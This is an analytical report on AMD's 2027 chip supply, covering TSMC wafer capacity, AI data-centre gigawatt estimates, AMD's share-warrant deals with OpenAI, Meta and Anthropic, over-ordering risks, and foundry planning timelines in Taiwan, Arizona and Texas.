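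AMD's accounts give a rough idea of how much of TSMC's output it uses. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD had revenue of $13.4 billion and a gross margin of 56%, so its products cost it about $5.9 billion. Even if all of that had gone to TSMC, AMD would have accounted for only about an eighth of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue that quarter, and some of it went to memory makers, packaging companies and others. AMD has to buy wafers well before it sells chips, so it may be fairer to use its expected fourth-quarter costs of about $7.7 billion, which would raise the maximum share to a sixth.

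AMD is thus a large customer but far from a dominant one. At a 55% margin, its 2027 outlook implies that its production costs, across all suppliers, will be about $19 billion higher than in 2026. TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast amounts to $213 billion a year, so its ordinary growth, as in the table, could cover its part of AMD's increase without reducing deliveries to other customers.

The pool is also less fixed than the table implies. AMD's orders give suppliers more reason to expand, and the packaging companies it is investing with in Taiwan add to the total. A weaker PC market would also free up capacity. Su told analysts in November that AMD was planning for a double-digit percentage fall in PC shipments in 2027, according to Kovar. Where PC chips and server CPUs use the same process, AMD can use wafers it no longer needs for PCs to make server CPUs without taking supply from any AI company.

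AMD's newest chips use 2-nanometre wafers, for which phone makers are among the main competitors. Where rival accelerators use 3-nanometre wafers, AMD can expand without taking wafers from them. But TSMC moves equipment between some of its older advanced processes, and all accelerators that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) compete for that memory, whichever wafers they use. If memory limits the industry's output, each extra HBM stack for AMD leaves one fewer for other companies, however many 2-nanometre wafers TSMC can make. Whether AMD adds to total supply therefore depends on the scarcest input, as does AMD's own output.

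### Three gigawatts out of how many

The figure of roughly 3 gigawatts for AMD systems that customers plan to install in 2027 is less certain than it looks, because it comes from Kovar's account of the analyst's question and Su gave no number of her own. It measures planned installations, not the number of chips AMD will make or the capacity that will be running by December.

One can estimate the total from cloud companies' capital spending, which will reach about $1.17 trillion in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *AI供應鏈2027仍有好光景 電力與監管壓力2028顯現* (2026). The table below assumes that AI takes 60% to 90% of this money and that a complete gigawatt costs $40 billion to $60 billion, depending on the chips, the building and the power supply.

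| Estimate | Share of spending on AI | Cost per gigawatt | AI capacity added in 2027 | AMD's 3 gigawatts as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | $60 billion | 12 gigawatts | 26% |
| Middle | 75% | $50 billion | 18 gigawatts | 17% |
| High | 90% | $40 billion | 26 gigawatts | 11% |

About a sixth is a reasonable central guess, with a wide margin of error. Cloud companies will spend part of the 2027 money on sites that open later, which would make the true total smaller. AI laboratories and smaller operators also build capacity outside these budgets, which would make it larger.

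The low estimate of the total is hard to reconcile with what rivals have reserved. Under that estimate, AMD would supply 26% of the new gigawatts. If Nvidia supplied 60%, in line with its share of TSMC's advanced packaging, only 14% would be left for Google, Amazon and every other company that designs its own accelerators. The high estimate would leave them 29%. Packaging is an imperfect guide to power because accelerators differ in how much packaging they need per gigawatt, but it suggests that AMD's share is nearer to the middle or lower figures. On the same basis, Nvidia would supply about 11 gigawatts in the middle case, between three and four times as much as AMD.

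AMD's share looks even smaller when measured in money. Its outlook implies about $75 billion in data centre revenue, including CPUs. Even if cloud companies bought all of it, that would be 6% of the $1.17 trillion in their budgets. Those budgets also pay for land, buildings and power equipment, which explains some of the difference.

The pool argument affects these shares too. Let $d$ be the fraction of AMD's inputs that rivals would have turned into accelerators of their own if AMD hadn't bought them. AMD's net addition, in gigawatts, is then

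$$3(1 - d)$$

If rivals could have used a quarter of the inputs, AMD adds 2.25 gigawatts that would not otherwise exist, or about 13% of the middle estimate. If they could have used three quarters, AMD adds 0.75 gigawatts, or 4%. Nobody outside the supply chain can measure $d$, but it is unlikely to be close to zero while TSMC and the memory makers have more orders than they can fill.

Losing a sixth of new capacity would be painful for buyers. But if AMD's 3 gigawatts are part of the 18 and demand exceeds that total by 30%, as in the earlier example, buyers would want over 5 gigawatts more than AMD and its rivals together plan to install.

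The $1.17 trillion is only a forecast. In *供應鏈以AI為核心重構 「站隊站對」成決勝關鍵* (2026), DIGITIMES reports that its research arm expects demand to keep rising in 2027, but that returns on investment and market confidence will affect how much it rises.

### How to tell whether the shortage is easing

Scarcity is difficult to measure because a seller can end a shortage on paper, without adding any computing power, by raising prices until enough buyers give up. Wei told shareholders in June that TSMC would keep its prices stable, according to Morales. When a manufacturer holds prices down while demand exceeds supply, some buyers wait longer or get no allocation, and prices are a poor measure of the shortage.

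The hourly rent of a GPU is the most direct measure of scarcity for an ordinary buyer, but it is imperfect because large customers take most new chips under long contracts. The open rental market gets what is left, including many older chips. The rent of an old GPU can fall because a better one has arrived, even if the new one is sold out. A useful comparison would hold the amount of work fixed, for example by tracking the cost of running the same AI model on whichever chip runs it most cheaply.

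Delivery times measure waiting that prices don't reflect. But customers who expect a long wait often place the same order with several suppliers, which lengthens each supplier's queue, and cancel the rest once one order is delivered. These cancellations can clear a queue faster than any factory could have filled the orders.

Cloud companies also publish order backlogs, the value of services that customers have signed for but not yet received. A backlog doubles if customers sign for four years instead of two, even if they need no more each year. A few AI laboratories can account for much of the total, and their ability to pay depends on future fundraising.

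Most people notice usage limits on AI services, such as a cap on requests per day. These limits can mean that the operator lacks chips, but a company that charges a flat monthly fee would cap its heaviest users even with chips to spare, because each extra request costs it money and brings in none.

In the third quarter, TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% from a year earlier and its revenue rose 50.9%, both in Taiwan dollars. Its inventory fell from 87 days to 82 as it shipped more wafers. The profit growth and the fall in inventory are consistent with a company that sells everything it can make, but they are backward-looking, and profit can rise for other reasons, such as a shift towards more profitable products. TSMC's gross margin fell from the previous quarter to 66.4%, mainly because of the start-up costs of 2-nanometre production.

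These measures are easier to interpret alongside how busy the machines are. Falling rents probably mean that new supply is relieving the shortage if data centres are running near full capacity, but weak demand is the likelier cause if machines stand idle.

### Whether a second large supplier helps anyway

If total supply stays tight, economic theory gives only limited support to the claim that competition between AMD and another large supplier would lower prices in the short run. If one seller has 100 chips and buyers want 130, the price depends on what buyers will pay for the last chip available. Splitting the same 100 chips between two sellers doesn't change that, because each can sell all its chips without undercutting the other. Competition starts to lower prices when one of them has chips left to sell.

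The server CPU market is the closest test so far of whether a rapidly growing second supplier lowers its prices while demand exceeds supply. AMD's average price there has risen along with its sales. This evidence is imperfect because newer CPUs do more work, so the average price can rise while the cost of a given amount of computing falls. Prices might also have risen faster without AMD.

There is some evidence that the largest buyers of accelerators get better terms. The share warrants AMD has given customers work much like a discount on the chips. AMD offered them during a shortage, which suggests that a supplier trying to win business from Nvidia has to compete for important customers even when it can sell everything it makes. The warrants may partly compensate customers for adapting their software, in which case the true saving is smaller.

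When a laboratory moves a one-gigawatt order from Nvidia to AMD, every buyer behind it in Nvidia's queue moves up, provided that Nvidia's output stays the same. But if AMD fills the order with memory or packaging that Nvidia would have used, Nvidia delivers less and the queue moves no faster. Other buyers therefore gain most when AMD brings in capacity that Nvidia could not or did not want to use.

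Smaller buyers are in the weakest position. AMD has already planned with its large customers where its GPUs will go, so a start-up without a contract may never buy one directly. It can instead rent computing power from a cloud company that has bought them, and it benefits if Microsoft or Oracle has AMD capacity left over after serving its own products and largest customers.

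## The case that demand may fall short of the supply being built

AMD's suppliers are expanding because customers have told them what they plan to buy. Sceptics doubt those plans because buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need, and because some of AMD's biggest customers can pay only if investors keep funding them or AI earns much more than it does now. Either problem could produce a glut soon after the new capacity opens. Customers' inability to pay could create a glut at current prices even if people want as much computing power as ever.

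### How a shortage inflates orders

Suppose a cloud company needs 100 accelerators and orders 100 from each of two suppliers, a practice known as double ordering. Together the suppliers plan for 200 and reserve wafers, packaging and memory to match. When the first 100 arrive, the company cancels the other order, and one supplier has prepared to make 100 chips that have no buyer.

Orders can grow even if no buyer places duplicates. A buyer that uses 10 chips a month and waits three months for delivery has to keep 30 on order. If the wait lengthens to six months, the buyer needs 60 on order. The invented figures below assume that deliveries stay at 10 a month and that each change in the wait takes three months.

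| Stage | Chips used per month | Wait | Chips on order at the end | New orders per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 10 | 3 months | 30 | 10 |
| The wait lengthens | 10 | 3 to 6 months | 60 | 20 |
| The wait stays long | 10 | 6 months | 60 | 10 |
| The wait shortens | 10 | 6 to 3 months | 30 | 0 |

The buyer uses 10 chips a month throughout, but its orders double, return to normal and then stop for three months. A supplier that mistook the doubling for growth would open its new capacity just as orders stopped, and that capacity would shorten the wait for chips.

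AMD went through a similar slump in PC chips. Households and companies bought computers heavily during the pandemic, and PC makers built up stocks of parts. On 6 October 2022 AMD warned that its revenue for the quarter just ended would be about $5.6 billion, rather than the $6.7 billion it had forecast two months earlier. It blamed a weak PC market and PC makers using up their stocks instead of buying.

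| Quarter | AMD's revenue from PC chips |
|---|---|
| Second quarter 2022 | $2.2 billion |
| Third quarter 2022 | $1.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter 2022 | $0.9 billion |
| First quarter 2023 | $0.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2023 | $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter 2023 | $1.5 billion |

In the first quarter of 2023, AMD's PC chip revenue was 65% lower than a year earlier, while worldwide PC shipments fell about 29%, according to the research firm IDC. Much of the difference came from customers running down their stocks. In the call transcript published by 东方财富网, AMD says it now keeps its PC chip sales in line with what shops and PC makers sell on, so that stocks don't build up again.

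Accelerators are harder to over-order than PC chips. A customer has to adapt its software before it can switch between Nvidia and AMD, and both AMD and TSMC check that the customer will have sites and power for what it orders. But these checks are most reliable for the next year or so. OpenAI is buying AMD's accelerators while also developing its own, so AMD and the companies making OpenAI's chips may both be planning to supply the same growth in 2028 or 2029. That would inflate the industry's plans even if no customer placed duplicate orders.

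### The OpenAI agreement and the deals that followed

AMD has also given its customers a financial reason to buy. On 6 October 2025, AMD and OpenAI announced the 6-gigawatt agreement, in which AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, almost a tenth of the company, at one cent each.

OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages. The first batch vests when it deploys the first gigawatt, and further batches vest as its purchases rise to 6 gigawatts, according to OpenAI's announcement. AMD's share price must also reach set targets, including one of $600, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. Even after a batch vests, OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares, and the right expires on 5 October 2030, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 27 June.

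AMD repeated the arrangement with Meta in February 2026. In July it used cash instead, agreeing to invest in Anthropic, which plans to install 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs (Constantin, 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*).

| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Planned AMD GPUs | Up to 6 gigawatts | Up to 6 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
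| What AMD offers | Up to 160 million shares at $0.01 each | Up to 160 million shares at $0.01 each | Investment of up to $5 billion |
| First gigawatt | From the second half of 2026 | Binding order | First half of 2027 |

The AMD shares OpenAI can earn were worth about $33 billion when the companies announced the deal, according to GamesBeat, and would have been worth about $75 billion at AMD's closing price of $466.84 on 2 November 2026. If OpenAI earned them evenly, it would get 26.7 million shares per gigawatt, worth $5.5 billion at the original price and $12.4 billion at the November price. A complete gigawatt costs $40 billion to $60 billion, so the value of the shares has risen from roughly a tenth of that cost to between a fifth and a third. It is a larger proportion of what AMD receives, since much of the cost goes on buildings and power equipment.

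AMD's existing shareholders bear this cost. If OpenAI and Meta earn all their shares, AMD will issue 320 million on top of the 1,632 million outstanding in July, and the two customers will then own about 16% of AMD.

### Why critics call these deals circular

AMD gives a customer shares for buying its chips. The purchase raises AMD's revenue, which can make those shares more valuable. The customer can then sell some of them to pay for more chips. An investor looking only at AMD's sales cannot tell how many chips the customer would have bought without the shares.

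The loop also works in reverse. If investors lose confidence in AI, AMD's shares fall, so the warrants lose value and the price targets become harder to reach. AI laboratories would lose part of their discount just as raising money elsewhere became more difficult.

AMD supports demand in less visible ways too. In June it was guaranteeing up to $4.1 billion of data centre rent for business partners, on leases of up to 15 years. It also has multi-year commitments to rent computing power from cloud companies, and expects to use that capacity itself or pass it on to others. If a cloud company bought AMD chips to provide the capacity, some of AMD's revenue would come from its own spending.

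AMD and OpenAI said the warrant would "further align strategic interests". Its conditions partly support that claim, because OpenAI gets no shares for purchases it doesn't make, which discourages it from placing orders and later cancelling them. AMD's cash also covers only a small part of its customers' bills. At the same cost per gigawatt, Anthropic's 2 gigawatts would cost $80 billion to $120 billion, of which AMD's $5 billion would cover 4% to 6%. "Circular" is a fair description of how these deals are structured, but AMD isn't paying for most of its own sales.

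The accounting makes the discount hard to see. Under American accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer generally deducts their value on the day of the grant from revenue, as it would a price cut. Later rises in the share price make the deal more generous but don't reduce revenue further. AMD classes the warrants as liabilities until they meet certain conditions, and a company normally has to revalue such a liability as its share price moves.

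No warrant shares had vested by 27 June, and the warrants had no effect on AMD's accounts for the first half of 2026. In the third quarter they caused a large non-cash adjustment to profit under standard accounting rules, according to 东方财富网. AMD's adjusted earnings of $2.09 a share exclude that adjustment. The warrants don't affect free cash flow either, because AMD pays in shares. Both measures therefore reflect the sales that the warrants encourage but leave out the cost of the warrants.

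### How much depends on a few customers

The OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic deals could total 14 gigawatts over several years, according to Webull's *AMD Is Investing More Than $10 Billion in Taiwan*. OpenAI and Meta account for 12 of those gigawatts. AMD expects a small number of customers to keep providing a substantial part of its revenue, and their share is probably rising. The company told analysts in November that sales of AI products would overtake those of server CPUs in the fourth quarter. That implies AI sales of at least $6 billion, or more than a third of AMD's revenue. AI products have far fewer buyers than CPUs do.

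Most of the 14 gigawatts are planned but not firmly committed. Meta made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, according to AMD's February filing as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. AMD says only that OpenAI and Meta each intend to deploy up to 6 gigawatts. In June, AMD had $222 million of revenue still to come under contracts lasting more than a year. That excludes shorter contracts, which presumably cover most chip orders, but it suggests that customers had made few firm promises about the later gigawatts.

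AMD has faced questions about its dependence on OpenAI since their deal began. A year ago it said that it was working with several large customers and had planned its supply so that they could all deploy at once, according to the summary in Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. It has since signed Meta and Anthropic, which makes it less dependent on OpenAI. Having more customers protects AMD if one laboratory falls behind its rivals, but offers less protection if investors turn against AI laboratories in general.

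Unlike Meta and Microsoft, OpenAI can't pay for chips out of a large, profitable business. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Six gigawatts would cost $240 billion to $360 billion, or five to seven years of revenue at OpenAI's recent annual rate of $50 billion. OpenAI can spread this cost by renting from cloud companies, but they then have to borrow or spend the money first and rely on OpenAI to keep paying rent.

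### The evidence from autumn 2026

OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", and its third-quarter revenue was almost triple the figure a year earlier. Two flat months don't establish a trend, and customers may have moved to rivals such as Anthropic, which also buys from AMD. But OpenAI's plans assume rapid growth, so even a pause makes them harder to finance.

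At about the same time, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank was warning about what would happen if AI profits disappointed, not predicting that they would. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Borrowing on this scale makes chip orders sensitive to interest rates. If a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion and is paid for entirely with debt, each extra percentage point of interest adds $500 million a year.

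AMD's market value passed $1 trillion on 21 September (Ruberry, 2026, *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*), which works out at about $613 a share. The shares then fell 10.88% on 30 October and 7.52% on the next trading day (EconoTimes, 2026, *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry*), leaving AMD worth about $760 billion just before its record results. The shares partly recovered, but AMD lost another $67 billion in market value on 19 November and ended that day about a fifth below $1 trillion.

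Fear of weak AI demand explains only part of this. In mid-October, *US chip stocks face $2 trillion loss* (Mullick, 2026) blamed expectations of higher interest rates as well as the cost of AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* links a one-day fall across the industry to Intel and the PC market. *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling* (Phillips, 2026) attributes AMD's fall on 19 November partly to a short seller's report on its exposure to China and to investors selling AMD shares to buy Anthropic's. Anthropic is an AMD customer, so that money may even help it pay for AMD's chips.

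Meanwhile, Su said on 3 November that AMD's customers had expanded their plans for both EPYC and Instinct in the previous three months. Several laboratories were already working with AMD on multi-gigawatt installations of its next accelerator, the MI500. She also said that more than 10 million people had activated Meta's Muse agent in its first six weeks, a sign that people are using at least some of the new capacity. Forecasters still expect cloud companies' capital spending to rise to more than $1 trillion in 2027.

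Most of these plans predate the worst of the November sell-off, and customers usually take months to change a construction budget. Still, companies that have already paid for sites and power are unlikely to abandon a 2027 installation over a few bad weeks in the stock market. The gigawatts planned for 2028 and later are more at risk, since customers have made fewer binding commitments to them and will need to raise more of the money.

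### What AMD would owe if customers cut their orders

On 27 June AMD had $30.3 billion of commitments that it could not cancel without significant penalties. They were mainly for wafers, substrates and components, but also covered cloud computing, software and technology licences. It had to pay $17.4 billion in the second half of 2026, $5.5 billion in 2027 and $7.4 billion after that.

The $17.4 billion is close to what AMD needed for its sales and growing inventory in those six months. The $5.5 billion is only about 13% of the $42 billion its products are likely to cost it in 2027. AMD therefore seems to place most of its binding orders about half a year ahead, although it has probably added many for 2027 since June. If it follows the same pattern next year, it will owe around $23 billion in mid-2027 for the following six months.

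AMD could also lose more on the inventory it already owns, which grew from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion in September as it prepared for higher data centre sales. Prepaid expenses rose in the first half of the year, mainly because of advance payments to suppliers, according to Webull. AMD might not recover all of that money if it no longer wanted the parts.

If AMD's revenue grew by 40% in 2027 instead of 80%, sales would be about $21 billion lower than planned, and AMD would have no immediate use for about $9.4 billion of the planned chips and parts. If it had already committed to buying all of them, the loss would be painful but wouldn't threaten its survival, because it could still pay from the $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June. It could also sell some of the unused stock later, though accelerators lose value quickly once a newer generation is available.

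How much AMD would have to pay depends on why its customers cut back. AMD says it works with suppliers on the timing of deliveries and payments as business conditions change. If OpenAI moved its orders to Nvidia, TSMC could sell much of AMD's capacity to Nvidia and would have little reason to hold AMD to its contracts. If the whole industry cut back, no other buyer would want the capacity, and suppliers would press AMD to pay. AMD's business partners would also be more likely to default on rent that AMD has guaranteed. AMD would still owe $14 billion, over as long as 16 years, on its own new leases, which are mostly for data centres. It had signed these leases by August, but they had not started as of June.

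## Advanced wafers and planning three to five years ahead

AMD can get more wafers in 2027 even if TSMC can't make enough for all its customers, but by October 2026 almost no new decision could add much to the number of advanced wafers TSMC makes in 2027. Su's plans for the next three to five years concern later output. They add capacity only if TSMC builds more because of them. Otherwise, they just give AMD higher priority for capacity TSMC would have built anyway.

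### How far ahead AMD plans

AsiaOne reported that Su told reporters in Taipei that AMD could see very high demand for several years, "and so we need more advanced wafer capacity". She said the company was now planning three to five years ahead. 三立新聞網's *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* (2026) used the upper figure in its headline and reported that companies have to plan capacity five years in advance.

Wedelek, crediting the hardware site TechPowerUp, adds that the span used to be one to two years. Reuters gives no earlier figure. Wedelek also describes the span as the time AMD needs to bring a chip into production, not how far ahead it plans capacity. AMD's recent launches don't suggest that its chips take that long. It announced in April 2025 that TSMC had made the first working Venice silicon, and production was ramping up 13 months later. One site probably changed the meaning of a remark about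 planning when it summarised another site.

It is still plausible that AMD used to plan its wafer purchases one to two years ahead, since most of its binding orders in June fell within about half a year. That range can't apply to chip design, because a designer has to choose a manufacturing process years before a product goes on sale. Su's "now" implies that AMD plans further ahead than it used to, but the only source for the size of the change is one second-hand note.

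Planning three to five years ahead in October 2026 means planning for late 2029 to late 2031, so AMD's 2027 supply depends on plans it and TSMC made well before Su's visit.

### From bare ground to a finished chip

More advanced wafers usually require a new chip factory, or fab. The building has to keep out dust and vibration and needs a great deal of power and very pure water. TSMC took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona fab from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. It builds faster in Taiwan, where it has experienced contractors and established sites.

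When the building is ready, engineers install and adjust the machines, many of which TSMC must order well in advance. The second Arizona fab was at this stage in October 2026, according to 张. Volume production is due there in the third quarter of 2027, so this step and the next will take roughly nine to twelve months.

TSMC then has to qualify the process by showing that the line can make working chips reliably. A new process begins with "risk production", early runs for customers who accept that the process may still change. A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, is due to enter risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A fab that copies an existing process can move faster, but customers still have to check their own products there, as AMD did in Arizona with its 5th Gen EPYC processors.

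Even on a production line already running, an advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three to four months. Packaging and testing take several more weeks. A CPU that AMD ships in December 2027 therefore has to start as a blank wafer by about July, and an accelerator has to start earlier to reach a customer in a Helios rack that year.

The table applies these delays to decisions that AMD or TSMC might have made during Su's visit. The dates are estimates because they combine TSMC's schedules with an allowance of about five months for processing, packaging and testing.

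| Decision in October 2026 | Time to volume production | First extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| Give AMD more wafers from existing lines | None | Spring 2027 |
| Speed up equipment installation in a finished fab | 9 to 12 months | Around the end of 2027 |
| Add a fab at an established site in Taiwan | 15 to 20 months | Second half of 2028 |
| Redesign a processor for another foundry | 2 years or more | 2029 |
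| Start a new fab in the United States | 3½ to 5 years | 2030 to 2032 |

The Taiwanese figure comes from a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan that TSMC announced on 15 October, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. TSMC may have prepared the site before announcing the project, so 15 months is probably close to the minimum.

Only the decision to give AMD more wafers from existing lines could substantially increase its AI chip supply in 2027. That decision does not increase total wafer output, so the wafers have to come from another customer or from AMD's own PC chips.

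TSMC can raise output without new buildings. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and getting more wafers from its existing machines. It can also reduce faults. If 75 dies in every 100 work instead of 60, the same wafers yield 25% more working chips. These improvements could still help in 2027, but TSMC was already working on them and had good reason to continue without a request from Su.

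### What a chip designer gives in return

A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, has to pay for a fab years before it sells the wafers, so it wants to know what its customers will buy. At a minimum, a designer such as AMD can give it a forecast. If AMD forecasts 100 units and later orders 60, the foundry bears the cost of the idle equipment, though it may trust AMD's next forecast less.

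Firm orders move some of the risk to AMD, which has to pay for the wafers even if its customers no longer want the chips. With a prepayment, AMD also risks losing the money it has already paid. A "take-or-pay" contract shifts the most risk to AMD, which would commit to buying a minimum volume and owe money for any shortfall, whether or not the foundry makes the wafers. AMD's terms with TSMC are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how the two companies would divide a loss.

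Such a contract has cost AMD money before. In 2009 AMD spun off its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries, and agreed to keep buying wafers from it. PC sales then weakened and AMD's forecast proved wrong, but the contract protected GlobalFoundries. In December 2012, AMD agreed to pay it $320 million to be released from part of its take-or-pay commitment for that quarter.

A long-range commitment can create capacity by reducing the foundry's risk. Suppose TSMC expects demand in some future year to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units, with every level equally likely. Each unit of demand it can't meet costs it a profit of $m$, and each unit of capacity that stands idle costs it $c$. TSMC should keep adding capacity until the expected gain from one more unit equals the expected loss, which gives a total of

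$$K = 100 + 100 \times \frac{m}{m + c}$$

If $m$ and $c$ are equal, TSMC builds 150 units. If its customers agree to cover half the cost of idle capacity, $c$ halves and TSMC builds 167. The customers' promise has created 17 units that would not otherwise exist. (Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.)

A forecast alone leads TSMC to build more only if it raises TSMC's estimate of total demand. If TSMC believes AMD will grow at Nvidia's expense, it still builds 150 units, and AMD's forecast changes only who gets them. TSMC is unlikely to simply accept AMD's figures, since it checks demand itself.

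AMD's long-range plans appear to have been mostly forecasts as of June, when its accounts showed only $7.4 billion of binding commitments falling after 2027. That is less than a fifth of its likely cost of sales in 2027 alone. AMD may have signed larger commitments since. Forecasts help TSMC decide what kind of fab to build and when, but they leave it with most of the risk.

### Whether AMD can get enough wafers in 2027

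TSMC is building nearly 20 fabs. Over the next few years it plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. It spent $13.8 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Its 2026 capital budget and the spending analysts expect in 2027 would total about $137 billion, compared with about $101 billion in the three years from 2023 to 2025.

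TSMC's plans for 3-nanometre chips are good evidence that the shortage is real, because new fabs are expensive. The company normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it is now building new 3-nanometre fabs in Arizona and Japan and two in Tainan. These fabs matter to AMD because the MI455X combines 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre dies. The earlier of the two Tainan fabs should start volume production in the first half of 2027, early enough to contribute some chips that year.

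AMD's CPUs depend more heavily on the 2-nanometre process. TSMC started volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025 and is raising output at several fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. In May 2026 AMD announced that its Venice server CPU, the first high-performance computing product on the process, was ramping up in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD unveils US$10 billion Taiwan AI investment* (2026). AMD plans to use the same process for Verano, another server CPU, so it will need 2-nanometre wafers for years.

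AMD will need a large part of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity, even after that capacity more than doubles in 2027. The process brought in at most $3.7 billion for TSMC in the third quarter of 2026, or about $15 billion at an annual rate. If AMD spent a fifth of its expected $42 billion production costs in 2027 on 2-nanometre wafers, they would cost it roughly $8.5 billion. That is more than half of the $15 billion, and more than a quarter if the figure doubles. The fifth is only an assumption, but at that level AMD would have to be one of the biggest customers for the process, alongside phone makers with large orders.

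AMD made few Venice chips in the first half of 2026, so simply holding production at its end-of-2026 rate throughout 2027 would give it many more. AMD also seems to have asked for capacity early. TrendForce's *AMD’s Lisa Su Reportedly to Visit TSMC for 2nm Capacity* (2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report in May that Su might meet Wei to secure 2-nanometre wafers and advanced packaging. If she did, the two companies had probably settled much of AMD's 2027 allocation before October.

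AMD will probably get considerably more advanced wafers in 2027, partly because TSMC is making more and partly because AMD began using the process early. It has less room to go beyond its plan. If AMD's customers asked for another 20% in mid-2027, TSMC would have to take wafers from another buyer, and most of those wafers wouldn't become finished chips until 2028.

### Arizona and the question about Texas

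A reporter in Taipei asked Su whether TSMC had discussed a possible Texas investment with AMD. She did not answer directly, but said AMD needed more advanced wafers. Her reply is weak evidence of any such talks. TSMC had not yet publicly confirmed its interest in Texas, and a customer would normally leave that announcement to its supplier. Nine days later, Wei confirmed that TSMC had sent a team to evaluate the state.

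TSMC then applied for Texas tax relief on 23 November but said it had not made a final decision, according to 謝's *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠* (2026). The Brazos County site covers more than 3,200 acres. By 2 December, the state's comptroller had backed the application and the local school district had scheduled a public hearing for 10 December, as KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) reports.

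The application describes a $22.6 billion project that would start making 2-nanometre or more advanced chips in 2031, according to Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the cost, and TSMC has budgeted most of that for 2030. The total is probably enough for only one fab, since each costs $20 billion or more, according to Stan (2026), in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*. Production in Texas would start too late to help AMD meet Su's pledge for 2027, but 2031 falls just within the five years that she says AMD now plans for.

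TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including $100 billion added in July 2026, according to Georgia Asian Times' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). In Phoenix on 4 December, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC confirmed the lower figure, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). The money is for six to more than ten advanced-processor fabs, packaging plants and a research centre, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

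Su was in Phoenix that day to see TSMC break ground on its fifth Arizona fab. If it takes as long as the first one did, it will reach volume production in mid-2030. AMD (2026) announced the same day that it plans to make Venice in Arizona on the 2-nanometre process, and later products there on A14. But TSMC intends the second Arizona fab for 3-nanometre chips, so Venice will probably have to wait for a later fab. Arizona is therefore unlikely to add many Venice chips in 2027, but it gives AMD a source of wafers outside Taiwan, which would be valuable if a conflict or an earthquake stopped production on the island.

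### Samsung and Intel as second sources

AMD could reduce its dependence on TSMC by giving some work to Samsung, which has a foundry as well as a memory business. In June 2026, Nikkei Asia listed AMD among the companies that had placed orders with Samsung's foundry or were negotiating with it (TechSpot, *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand*, 2026). The talks reportedly concerned CPUs for 2028 (Design & Reuse, *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production*). AMD was still evaluating a partnership in October, after Su's visit to Seoul (Farooqui, *AMD continues to evaluate a chipmaking partnership with Samsung*, 2026).

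Even a quick decision would not have produced Samsung-made processors in 2027. Each foundry has its own rules for how small and how close together the parts of a circuit can be, so AMD can't send Samsung a design it made for TSMC. Its engineers would have to redo much of the physical layout, order and check test chips, and then qualify the product for customers. Samsung has also had trouble with yield, the proportion of dies that work. A foundry with poor yield can have free capacity and still deliver few usable chips. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* discusses Samsung's yield problems in connection with the company's $16.5 billion deal with Tesla.

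TecStudio's *Samsung Foundry fecha acordo com AMD para produzir base de chips HBM* (2026) reports that Samsung has already agreed to make base dies for AMD in Taylor, Texas, and that AMD will take nearly all the capacity of a fab there. The report comes from one small Brazilian site, and neither company has confirmed it. A base die sits at the bottom of a stack of high-bandwidth memory and controls it. These dies might ease a memory shortage, but they would not replace the processor wafers AMD buys from TSMC.

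Intel also makes chips for other companies, but it competes with AMD in CPUs and is struggling to meet demand for its own. Selling advanced wafers to AMD could reduce Intel's CPU sales. Intel might still do it if AMD paid enough or if it had spare capacity on a process it didn't need for its own products, but there is little sign that it will supply AMD in 2027.

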